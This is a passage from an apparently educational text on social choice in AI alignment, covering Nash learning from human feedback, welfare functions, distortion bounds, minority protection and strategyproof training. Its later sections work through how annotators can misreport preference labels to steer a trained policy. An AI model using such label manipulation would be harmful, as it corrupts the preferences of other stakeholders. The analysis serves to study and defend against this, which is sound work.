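Whether a lottery may treat similar cases differently depends on the decision. The dispatcher handles a stream of donations, so a fixed rota of five to the nearest recipient, two to the neediest and three to the longest waiting would give the same shares as a lottery. A hospital with a single kidney cannot share it out over time, and two patients in the same position could reasonably object to different treatment. A fixed choice would treat them alike, but it would always overrule one majority in the cycle. A lottery is unsuitable for questions of fact, because if a cycle comes from confused judgements about a safe dose of a medicine, drawing among the answers means giving some patients the wrong dose.

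### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model's policy is already a lottery over responses, but there are far too many possible responses for a table of margins. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced, trains the policy to approximate the lottery directly. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the chance that a random person prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′. The aim is

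$$\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Developers look for the policy with the highest win rate against the opponent that does best against it. This is a game between two policies, and a solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. The win rate is one half plus half the expected margin (as a share of the population), so the best policy in this game is a maximal lottery. Against the dispatcher's 50–20–30 mixture, every opponent wins exactly half the time.

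Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove the equivalence and extend it to people who are indifferent between two responses, provided they choose each with equal probability. An indifferent annotator may tend to pick the response on the left, so developers should shuffle the order of the responses.

*Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) describes a procedure from Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt by which a system can reach a maximal lottery without calculating it. The system starts with an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for an alternative. It repeatedly draws two balls, asks a random person which alternative they prefer, repaints the loser in the winner's colour and puts both back. Occasionally, it also repaints a random ball in a random colour. Under some technical conditions, the average proportions of the colours in the urn approach a maximal lottery.

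When the urn holds the dispatcher's mixture, 20 per cent of draws pair a with b, and a gains a net 0.3 balls from each. Another 30 per cent pair a with c, and a loses a net 0.2 balls from each. The gain and the loss are both 0.06 balls per draw, so a's share stays level on average. The procedure needs only one answer at a time and no record of who gave it. Heymann adapts it to neural networks, so the lottery can vary with what the system knows about the user, and tests it on generated data.

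Training a language model by self-play follows similar logic. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, a preference model compares them, and training makes the ones with high win rates more likely. In a cycle, once a response becomes common, training starts to favor whatever beats it, so the policy may keep circling. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their version of self-play, the average of the policies from all rounds converges, but developers normally deploy the last policy. Halving the bound on the average's remaining error takes four times as many rounds.

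In practice both sides also pay a penalty for leaving the starting policy π₀, as in ordinary RLHF. At the resulting equilibrium,

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta P(y\succ\pi)}$$

where a larger β again means a weaker penalty. With β = 10 and a starting policy that produces a, b and c equally often, the dispatcher's equilibrium is 44, 32 and 24 per cent, some way from the lottery. If the starting policy produces b 80 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, the equilibrium is 31, 66 and 3 per cent. Policy b remains the most common, although 65 of the 100 stakeholders prefer a to it. The results of Liu and colleagues apply when the penalty is close to zero, so they do not guarantee that a policy trained with an ordinary penalty will follow the majority.

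Self-play also takes more computation than optimising a fixed score. Five responses to a prompt require five scores from a reward model but ten comparisons from a model that compares pairs, and the policy must generate new responses in every round. The general model of Zhang and colleagues removes most of the extra comparisons, but not the extra rounds. Developers may still accept the extra computation for reasons other than cycles, since Nash learning also has optimal guarantees on average welfare, as Halpern and colleagues note.

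### Tests on language models

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from each imaginary population, then trained one copy by ordinary RLHF and another by self-play.

| Population | Ordinary RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
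| The same people without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| One each of red, green, blue; green, blue, red; blue, red, green | Green, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first population has the same pattern as the five annotators, with blue as the Condorcet winner and red as the Borda winner. In the last population, the three colours are symmetrical, so the reward model should score them equally. Chance variation in training gave one colour a slightly higher score, and RLHF then amplified that difference until the policy chose that colour with certainty.

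The experiment confirms that a real training run can approximate the lottery, but the conditions were easy. The model chose among three one-word answers to a single prompt, and the researchers knew the population's preferences exactly. The experiment also tested independence only in a case with a Condorcet winner, where the lottery satisfies it automatically.

Zhang and colleagues trained a larger model, Llama-3-8B, on ordinary prompts with two forms of self-play, using either a Bradley–Terry or a general preference model to judge the responses. Another language model compared the trained policies' answers with GPT-4-turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard benchmark. When training method, preference model size and round were the same, the policies trained with the general model had higher win rates in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. They also wrote longer responses in all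 12, which language-model judges tend to favour. The Bradley–Terry policies had higher win rates in ten of the 12 when the benchmark controlled for length.

The general model predicted preferences better than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a test of reward models. It led by 7.4 points when both started from a two-billion-parameter model, and by 1.3 points when both started from an eight-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, a model picks the better of two responses to each prompt, so these gains may not come from representing cycles.

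Such results are to be expected if cycles are rare in ordinary training data. Liu and colleagues prove that when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, fully optimised RLHF and Nash learning produce the same response. Before adopting self-play, developers could collect all three pairwise comparisons for a sample of response triples, from enough people to rule out sampling error, and check whether a general preference model predicts held-out comparisons better than a single score does.

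## Average welfare, minorities and the limits of a single rule

Voting axioms concern rankings, and rankings don't show how much anyone gains or loses. A rule can respect every unanimous preference and always choose the Condorcet winner, yet pick an option that helps most people slightly and harms the rest badly. Judging this requires utilities, which are numbers that measure how much each person benefits from an option. A welfare function combines everyone's utilities for an option into one number, and the rule chooses the option with the highest number.

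### Three ways to combine gains

Suppose the food-donation charity serves three pantries and estimates how many deliveries each would get per month under each of the dispatcher's three policies. If every delivery is worth the same, a pantry's number of deliveries can serve as its utility.

| Policy | Near pantry | Middle pantry | Far pantry | Average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
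| Nearest (a) | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5.33 | 1 | 50 |
| Neediest (b) | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4.67 | 3 | 72 |
| Longest wait (c) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4 | 64 |

Average welfare, also called utilitarian welfare, is highest under a. Maximin welfare, the utility of whoever is worst off, is highest under c. Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, is highest under b. Moving from a to b triples the far pantry's deliveries and cuts the other two pantries' deliveries by 20 and 40 per cent, and the product rises because the proportional gain outweighs the proportional losses.

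If the pantries voted, a would beat both b and c by two to one, and b would also lose to c. The votes would not change if the far pantry got 20 deliveries under c instead of four, even though c would then provide 28 deliveries in total and a only 16.

All three functions depend on how the charity measures utility. If the far pantry has no other supplier, each delivery might be worth five times as much to it. The average then favours c and maximin favours a, the reverse of their earlier results. Nash welfare still favours b, because all three products are five times larger. But Nash welfare depends on what counts as zero. If every pantry instead gets ten additional deliveries from elsewhere and the charity counts them, the products become 3,300, 3,042 and 2,744, so Nash welfare favours a.

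This is a serious problem for anyone who has only comparisons, which show the differences between a person's scores but not where zero is. Adding four to all the far pantry's scores would not change any of its answers. The average would still favour a, but maximin and Nash welfare would switch to it. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's scores gives the same ranking for every set of scores that fits the comparisons. They choose the plain average because other weights would count people unequally. Developers who prefer maximin or Nash welfare have to set the zero point some other way, for instance by measuring each group's gain over the starting policy.

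### How much average welfare a method can lose

Even average welfare is hard to maximise. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average but win 50.3 per cent of their comparisons against each of the others. They therefore have the highest Borda score, and a reward model fitted to the pooled answers ranks them first.

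Distortion measures how bad such losses can get. It is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method delivers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put every utility between 0 and 1 and assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

$$P(\text{the person prefers } x \text{ to } y)=\sigma\big(k\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

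The sharpness of people's preferences, k, measures how reliably they choose the option that is better for them. With k = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. If the values differ by only 0.2, they choose the better one 73 per cent of the time. Participants in the kidney-allocation study were about 99 per cent consistent on easy cases, which would imply a k of at least 4.6.

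Randomness in people's choices is useful here because people choose the response they prefer more often when their preference is stronger. If they always chose it, however slight the preference, the distortion of Borda and Copeland would have no limit.

The guarantee for Nash learning, which approximates a maximal lottery, has a short proof. Let U be the average utility of a response or policy. Gölz and colleagues bound the Bradley–Terry curve by straight lines, which gives

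$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{k}{4}\,U(x)-\left(\sigma(k)-\tfrac12\right)U(y)$$

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Taking the Nash policy as x and the best policy as y makes the left-hand side at least zero, and rearranging gives

$$\frac{U(\text{best})}{U(\text{Nash})}\;\le\;\frac{k/4}{\sigma(k)-\frac12}=\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

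With k = 5, this is 2.53, so the policy delivers at least 39 per cent of the best achievable average. For Borda, and so for ordinary reward learning without a penalty, Gölz and colleagues had to use the straight-line bound twice, which squared the limit. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, found a limit for both Borda and Copeland that is only twice the one for Nash learning.

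| Limit on distortion | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 1.31 | 2.53 | 5.00 |
| Borda, 2025 | 1.72 | 6.42 | 25.00 |
| Borda and Copeland, 2026 | 2.63 | 5.07 | 10.00 |

The newer limit grows roughly linearly rather than quadratically, but it is lower only when k is above about 3.8. It also assumes that people give full rankings and that every opponent counts equally in the Borda score, while the 2025 limit allows some responses to appear more often than others. Neither rule can do much better when k is large, because each has cases where its distortion comes close to k.

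No method can beat the figure for Nash learning if each person answers only one comparison and there are many responses. Suppose k = 5 and about 2.5 per cent of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The two groups' answers cancel out, so people split evenly on every pair of responses. A method can then pick out a only by luck, even though a has an average utility of about 0.025 and every other response has about 0.01. More informative answers can help. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time an annotator takes to answer can indicate how strongly they prefer one response.

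### When the policy must stay near its starting point

In practice, developers limit how far the policy can move from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues therefore compare the trained policy with the best policy that is no further from that starting point. The bound for Nash learning stays the same, because the proof requires only that the opponent could be that best policy.

Ordinary reward learning does much worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with k. In a version of Gölz and colleagues' example, k = 5, and 97.5 per cent of people value responses a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1 respectively. The other 2.5 per cent value only b, at 1. Annotators see c a thousand times as often as a or b, so the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Response b beats c in 3.1 per cent of their comparisons, while a does so in 3.0 per cent, so b scores higher than a.

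This would not matter if the policy could switch to c, which nearly everyone prefers. But suppose the starting policy produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c, and training can change it only enough to favour a or b. Training then favours b, with an average utility of 0.025, over a, with 0.195, a loss by a factor of nearly eight. With k = 10, a minority of one in 5,000 and even rarer comparisons between a and b, the factor is 500.

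The construction relies on a large mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the starting policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward learning can be when the two match. If developers can choose pairs of responses freely, instead of drawing them independently, the distortion has no limit. Gölz and colleagues see this as a risk for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes on pairs of language models and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

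All these results concern averages, so a method with no distortion could still ignore a minority. If 60 people get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from response B, and 40 people get the reverse, always choosing A gives the highest average utility but leaves the 40 with 0.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply maximin welfare to groups of annotators. With r_g as the reward function of group g, they look for the policy that maximises

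$$\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_g(y)]$$

minus the usual penalty for leaving the starting policy.

Developers need to know which answers came from the same annotator and must choose the number of groups, but they don't need to know which group each annotator belongs to. They start with one reward model per group and assign each annotator to the model that best predicts that annotator's answers. They then refit each model to its own annotators' answers and repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. In each round of policy training, they find the group with the lowest average reward and adjust the policy to raise that group's reward.

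For the main test, GPT-4 simulated annotators with two sets of preferences, and the sorting procedure grouped them all correctly after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues also fitted a single reward model to each of several mixtures of the two groups.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
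| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even with a majority of only two to one, the single model predicted the minority's choices no better than a coin toss. Policies trained with such models also served the minority worse than maximin policies did. Across three pairs of groups and the three unequal mixtures, the maximin policy's win rate with the minority was 4 to 16 percentage points higher. Its win rate with the majority was usually higher too, and at most about one point lower. With only 50 test prompts, any one of these win rates could easily be off by seven points, but the minority did better under the maximin policy in all nine comparisons.

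The main objection to maximin is that it ignores group size. Suppose 99 per cent of people value response y at 0.9 and z at 0.3, while the other 1 per cent value y at 0.2 and z at 0.25. Maximin chooses z, which is better for the small group by 0.05 and worse for everyone else by 0.6. A group that no response satisfies could control the policy permanently, because it would always be the worst off.

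Fitted rewards make this worse because their zero points are arbitrary. If developers subtracted ten from all of one group's scores, its reward model would predict the same answers, but training would probably optimize for that group alone. The result also depends on the number of groups. With only two, people with a third point of view have to be grouped with others who disagree with them, and a few unusual annotators with a group of their own would have as much influence as everyone else combined. Developers can set a minimum group size and put the rewards on a common scale, but they have to justify both choices.

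### Giving each view its share

Under a proportional rule, a small group influences the policy only in proportion to its size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a group as everyone who ranks the same response first. Ideally, if 30 per cent of people rank a response first, the policy would choose it with 30 per cent probability. Choosing a random stakeholder's favourite achieves this exactly, but pairwise totals don't show which response each stakeholder ranks first.

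They do set an upper limit. If 60 per cent of people prefer c to a, at most 40 per cent can rank a first. For each response, let u(y) be its share of the vote in its worst head-to-head contest. Kim and colleagues set

$$\pi(y)=\frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)}$$

In the dispatcher's vote, the limits are 40 per cent for a, 35 for b and 25 for c. These add up to 100, so the policy matches the first-place shares exactly. The rule needs no group labels and no record of who gave each answer.

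The match between a group's size and its share of the output is often worse. If half the stakeholders rank a, b, c and the other half rank c, b, a, every pairwise contest is a tie, so a, b and c each get a third of the output. The supporters of a and of c each make up half the population but get only two-thirds of their fair share. Meanwhile, b gets a third of the output although nobody ranks it first. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on pairwise totals can always give every group more than 2/M of its fair share.

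In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy chose each film with a probability of at least 49 per cent of the share of people who ranked it first. Reward learning and Nash learning both gave zero probability to some groups' first choices. But the proportional policy's choice beat a randomly chosen film only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for reward learning and 77 per cent for Nash learning.

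Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gives extra weight to the responses with the highest limits. At the setting's extreme, the policy always chooses the response whose worst head-to-head result is best, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. No rule can guarantee both proportionality and the Condorcet principle, because the Condorcet principle gives all the probability to the Condorcet winner even when some people rank another response first.

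The effect was weaker when Kim and colleagues trained a language model on ordinary prompts. When GPT-4.1 simulated groups that preferred different styles, the group served worst got 50 per cent of its share, compared with 38 per cent with direct preference optimisation. For groups that wanted different levels of expertise, the figures were 14 and 13 per cent. Kim and colleagues think errors by GPT-4.1, which also sorted the responses into groups, hid part of the effect.

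Considering only first choices has drawbacks. If 5 per cent of people most want a dangerous answer and everyone else ranks it last, a proportional policy will produce it about one time in 20. Its average utility can also be very low. Alipour and Goyal prove that the distortion from drawing a random person's favourite grows in proportion to the number of alternatives. If k = 5 and everyone values one of 40 responses at 0.01 and the others at zero, first choices are almost random, so the policy picks the good response only 2.6 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues' rule picks it equally rarely, because all 40 responses have limits close to one half.

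Clones are another weakness. If the charity adds a near-copy of a, and stakeholders are evenly divided between the two, each copy has a limit of 40 per cent. Together they get 57 per cent of the donations, up from 40 per cent for a alone. Under a maximal lottery, adding the copy would not have changed the combined share.

### Comparing whole policies by rank

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid comparing utilities between people while still trying to protect minorities. They study systems that act repeatedly in a known environment, where each person has their own reward function. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. A person's rank for a policy is the fraction of the space of these points, by volume, that the person likes less. Multiplying all of someone's rewards by ten, or adding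 a constant to them, does not change these ranks.

For the dispatcher, the space is a triangle of all possible mixtures of a, b and c. Suppose each stakeholder values their first choice at 10 and their last at 0. The 40 who rank the options a, b, c value their second choice, b, at 2; the 35 who rank them b, c, a value c at 5; and the 25 who rank them c, a, b value a at 4.

| Policy | Rank for the 40 | Rank for the 35 | Rank for the 25 |
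|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Always b | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Always c | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Each a third of the time | 55% | 50% | 53% |

One rule that Alamdari and colleagues adapt is the proportional veto core. Roughly, any x per cent of people can veto x per cent of the possible policies. A coalition of 65 per cent can therefore block a policy if all its members prefer more than 35 per cent of the possible policies to it. The groups of 40 and 25 per cent can together block "always b", since they both prefer 80 per cent of all mixtures to it. Other coalitions can block "always a" and "always c" in the same way, so a fair dispatcher has to mix its policies.

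Another rule, quantile fairness, makes the lowest rank as high as possible. Mixing the dispatcher's three policies in shares of about 32, 34 and 34 per cent gives every group a rank of about 53 per cent. Branko Grünbaum's theorem in geometry implies that some policy always gives everyone a rank of at least 37 per cent, however many people there are. Choosing among three fixed policies offers no such guarantee, because each of the dispatcher's three is some group's last choice. In Alamdari and colleagues' experiments, quantile fairness looked especially good on measures of fairness.

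This rule is another form of maximin, so group size again has no effect. The 25 count as much as the 40, and so would one person with unusual preferences. That person has less power than under MaxMin-RLHF, though, since a change of scale can't make them appear worse off. The drawback is that someone who barely cares gets as much protection as someone with a great deal at stake.

The ranks also depend on which policies are possible. If the charity lists option a twice, mixtures that rely heavily on a fill more of the space of policies, and everyone's ranks change. Developers also need each person's complete reward function (up to scale) and must calculate volumes. This is practical for a dispatcher but not for a language model with an unlimited number of responses.

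### Learning the welfare function from past decisions

Developers may not know whether an organisation wants the average, maximin or something in between, but its past decisions may provide evidence. Many welfare functions belong to one family, the power means. For n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ,

$$W_p=\left(\frac{u_1^{\,p}+\dots+u_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

When p = 1, the power mean of people's utilities is their average. As p approaches 0, it ranks options the way Nash welfare does, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest utility. So p alone describes how much the decision-maker favours those who have least.

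Each decision narrows the range of possible values of p. In the three-pantry example, policy a has the highest welfare if p is above about 0.38, policy c if p is below about −0.38, and policy b for values in between. If the charity's director chose b, p probably lies between −0.38 and 0.38. Since directors are not perfectly consistent, developers would look for the p that makes the whole record of decisions most probable, much as they fit a reward model. Pardeshi and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*.

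This approach still faces the difficulty of comparing utilities, because the calculation needs everyone's utilities on a common scale. A fitted p can also mislead. If the director chose b only because the road to the far pantry was closed on certain days, p would reflect a practical constraint but look like a moral view. Even an accurate p describes how the organisation acted in the past, which its stakeholders may want to change. The result is probably most useful when shown to the director, who can accept or reject it.

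### When one rule is the wrong target

Every method described so far produces one policy for everybody. In the example with three lengths of summary, the best single policy has an average utility of 1.33. If each type of user got its preferred length, the average would be 3. Nobody would be worse off, because one reader's summary doesn't affect another's.

Developers can keep several reward functions instead of combining them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weighted ensemble of reward functions that reproduces the observed split of opinion. If 65 per cent of annotators prefer one response to another, the reward functions that agree with them should have 65 per cent of the total weight. No single Bradley–Terry score can match the dispatcher's three majorities, but an ensemble of three reward functions can, with 40 per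 cent of the weight on the ranking a > b > c, 35 per cent on b > c > a and 25 per cent on c > a > b.

An ensemble can match every split without containing people's actual views, because different sets of rankings can give the same pairwise totals. It also treats errors as opinions, so if one annotator in ten gets a sum wrong, a perfectly calibrated ensemble gives 10 per cent of its weight to the wrong answer. The method therefore suits questions of taste and value, which developers first have to separate from questions of fact.

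An ensemble also does not determine which user gets which policy. Drawing a policy at random for each conversation represents every view in some of the output, but a reader who wants short summaries may get a long one. Letting users choose, or learning their preferences from a few comparisons, produces a personalised system. Low-rank reward models need less storage for this than a complete model for each user, because they store only a few weights per person.

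According to Shirali and colleagues, a single policy is still preferable when the system can't identify the user's type, or when a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A user who distrusts vaccines should not get different facts about them, and a user who wants help with a weapon should not be able to select a reward function that permits it.

Other decisions need one answer because the same outcome affects several people. A kidney goes to one patient and a food donation to one pantry, even if some stakeholders would have chosen differently. Personalised models can still predict how each stakeholder would vote, but someone has to decide how to combine those votes. Even a fully personalised chatbot needs common rules for how to treat new users and which requests to refuse no matter who asks.

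## Stakeholders who misreport their preferences

Aggregation rules use the preferences people report, so a stakeholder can sometimes get a better result by misreporting them. In the food-donation example, honest rankings give policy b the highest Borda score, with 110 points to 105 for a and 85 for c. The 40 people who rank a, b, c would rather have a. If ten of them report a, c, b instead, b loses ten points and c gains ten, so a wins with 105 points to 100 for b and 95 for c, though six people misreporting this way would have been enough.

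The move can backfire. If more than 20 of the 40 make it, the winner is c, the policy all 40 like least. Other stakeholders can also misreport in response. After the first ten have switched, eleven of the 35 who rank b, c, a could report c, b, a. Then c, which has the lowest score under honest voting, would win with 106 points, and the eleven would avoid a, their last choice.

### The same move in pairwise labels

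The ten can do the same when annotators label pairs of responses instead of submitting rankings, by picking c whenever they compare b with c and answering everything else honestly. The pooled share preferring b to c falls from 75 to 65 per cent. Because the fitted scores follow the Borda order, a overtakes b. b led by only 0.07 points before the change and a leads by only 0.07 after it, but policy training magnifies the gap. With β = 10 and a starting policy that produces the three responses equally often, the system's behaviour changes as follows.

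| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| Ten misreport | 56% | 29% | 15% |

Lying also gives the ten more of c, so it can help or hurt them depending on how much they value b. If they value a at 10, b at 2 and c at 0, their average rises from 4.6 to 6.2. If they value b at 9 instead, their average falls from 9.1 to 8.2.

Checks for contradictory answers would not catch these stakeholders, because a, c, b is a consistent ranking. Their main difficulty is knowing that b is a's strongest rival, which is much harder when every pair of responses is new.

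### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no stakeholder can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 published proofs that dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that accept every possible combination of rankings, return a single winner and allow at least three alternatives to win. In a dictatorship, one fixed person's favourite always wins. With only two alternatives, majority rule is strategyproof, since a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less.

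Like Arrow's theorem, this one is a worst-case result. It guarantees that a stakeholder can gain by misreporting in at least one profile of preferences, but not that such profiles are common or that anyone would recognise one.

One way around the theorem is to require single-peaked preferences. Suppose five people with such preferences want answers of 50, 100, 150, 300 and 800 words. If the system uses the average, 280 words, the person who wants 800 can claim to want 3,400 and get exactly 800. If it uses the median, 150 words, that claim changes nothing, and a claim below 150 would only make answers shorter. The median is therefore strategyproof, but only while the options lie on a single line.

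Randomisation is another way, but a narrow one, because Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed alternatives. Following a randomly drawn stakeholder is strategyproof, but a maximal lottery is not. If ten of the 40 falsely claim to prefer b to a, the dispatcher's lottery over a, b and c shifts from 50, 20 and 30 per cent to 62.5, 25 and 12.5 per cent. The lie helps them because c's share is proportional to a's margin over b, which they have cut from 30 votes to 10. Nash learning aims at the same lottery, so it is open to the same manipulation.

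Payments can also remove the incentive to misreport. In the classic scheme, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, each person states what an outcome is worth to them in money and pays for the loss their report causes others. Suppose policy A is worth £20 more than policy B to one stakeholder, while B is worth £22 more than A to the rest. The first stakeholder can make policy A win by claiming £30, but must then pay £22 for a gain of £20. Several research groups have adapted such schemes to training from human feedback. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider payments often impractical and look for a method without them.

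### How far one annotator can move the policy

In this model, each of k annotators assigns weights to the features of a response and answers n fixed comparisons. An honest annotator answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, with some randomness. A strategic annotator answers as if they had different weights, chosen to steer the policy towards what they really want. The developers want the policy with the highest average utility.

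Suppose one annotator cares only about the first of two features and another cares only about the second. Response a has half a unit of each feature, and response b has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If the developers add up the annotators' fitted weights, response a wins with a score of 1 against 0.75, and each annotator gets 0.5 from it. But if the first annotator claims to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, this cancels out the other annotator's weight and response b wins. The first annotator then gets 0.75 and the other gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, because the liar can pretend to be the worst off.

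A single annotator can do far more damage than this. In a version of their construction, nine of ten annotators give accuracy a weight of 1. Response a has an accuracy of 0.99. Response b has an accuracy of 0, but it has 0.01 units of the only feature the tenth annotator cares about and 1 unit of a feature nobody cares about. If the tenth annotator claims to give that useless feature a weight of 9, response b beats response a by 9 to 8.91, and the group's true total utility falls from 8.91 to 0.01.

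The example works only if a liar can claim nine times the strength of feeling that everyone else reports. The lie would fail if the developers capped every weight at 1. The example also depends on a method that estimates each annotator's weights separately and adds them up. In an ordinary pooled fit, each answer counts once however strongly the annotator claims to feel, so someone who gives 1 per cent of the answers on a pair can shift the pooled share by at most one percentage point.

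### What a guarantee costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof training method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable welfare, where k is the number of annotators. Suppose each of 100 annotators has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all of them share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice has a total utility of 99, while the favourite of any one annotator, whether a fixed dictator or someone drawn at random, has a total of about 1. More data would not help, because the loss comes from ignoring everything except first choices.

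To escape this limit, they assume that the system can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then works as follows:

1. Fit weights to each annotator's answers, with a margin of error around them.
2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

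Suppose three annotators weight warmth at 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2. The mean is slightly positive, so averaging favours warm responses. If the third annotator exaggerates and reports −5, the mean falls to −1.57 and the system favours cold responses. The median stays at 0.1. Since each feature can be set separately, nobody can gain on one feature by lying about another.

With exact knowledge of the reported weights, the method would be fully strategyproof. With weights estimated from n answers per annotator and d features, two bounds hold with high probability, leaving out constants and logarithms:

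$$\text{gain from lying}\lesssim\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},\qquad \text{lost welfare}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here κ is large if an annotator's comparisons barely cover some policy the system might adopt, and κ* measures the same thing for the best policy alone. Halving the bound on the gain from lying takes four times as many answers. Shrinking the last term takes many more because it grows with the number of annotators. With 100 annotators, 20 features, and the constants and κ* set to one, each annotator would have to give 20 million answers to bring the term down to 0.1. The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound, but the March 2025 preprint by Kleine Buening and colleagues reported no experiments that would show this.

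The first term also relies on the assumption that the median of many annotators' weights approaches their mean, which is true when opinions are spread symmetrically but not in general. If 60 per cent of people give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40 per cent give it −1, the median is 0.1 and the mean is −0.34, however many people take part. The method then follows the majority, whose preference is mild, although the minority has more at stake. Feffer and colleagues found the same drawback in their study of averaged individual models.

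The assumption that features can vary independently is also doubtful for text. A response usually can't become more detailed without becoming longer, and when features are linked like this, a stakeholder can get a better result on one by misreporting their preference about another.

### When pooled training resists lying

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary pooled training. They again assume that people weigh features linearly. They also assume that the finished system faces pairs of options like those the annotators compared, and chooses between the two options with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply. Under these conditions, each person benefits exactly as much, on average, as if the system had settled each pair by copying a randomly chosen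 annotator's answer.

If annotators always pick the response they prefer, pooled training works like a separate vote on each pair of responses and is strategyproof, meaning that no annotator can gain by misreporting. A false answer makes the system less likely to choose the response that annotator prefers in that pair, and this loss outweighs any gain on other pairs.

In the dispatcher example, suppose the program only ever has to choose between two of its policies at a time, and the same ten people falsely report that they prefer c to b. The program then chooses a over b 52 per cent of the time instead of 48, but it also chooses a over c less often (53 per cent instead of 57) and b over c less often (52 instead of 58). If the ten value a at 10, b at 2 and c at 0, they gain an average of 0.27 when the choice is between a and b, but lose 0.33 when it is between a and c and 0.13 when it is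 between b and c.

This is consistent with Kleine Buening and colleagues' findings, because their annotators answer with some randomness. An honest annotator who rates one response a point above another picks it 73 per cent of the time, and can exaggerate that preference by picking it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when answers are noisy and training pools them, such exaggeration always benefits the annotator, and exaggerating more brings a larger benefit. Annotators whose honest answers already favour the same response every time cannot exaggerate in this way. Kleine Buening and colleagues' most damaging example also adds up individual weights, which lets a strong claim count for more than one vote.

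How much a person can still influence the result by misreporting depends on how consistently they would otherwise answer. Participants in the kidney-allocation studies gave their usual answer about 87 per cent of the time on controversial cases. One such person in a pool of 100 could raise their side's share by about 0.13 percentage points by giving that answer every time.

This result covers only cases that meet two conditions. First, each person's share of the answers must not depend on what they do, which rules out a public site where visitors decide how often to vote. Second, the model must choose between two responses, but a language model usually writes one from scratch. When the dispatcher could follow any of its three policies and training magnified the score gaps, the ten people benefited from lying.

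Copying a random annotator can also deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the best welfare, as Wojtowicz and colleagues prove, for instance when a few people care intensely about something that everyone else mildly opposes. But when they calculated its effects from real answers about kidneys, food donations, self-driving cars and chatbot responses, it lost only a limited part of the best welfare. In the kidney and donation data, people differed more in how much they cared than in which side they took. The loss was smaller where a large majority agreed more often.

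### Teaching neural networks to manipulate votes

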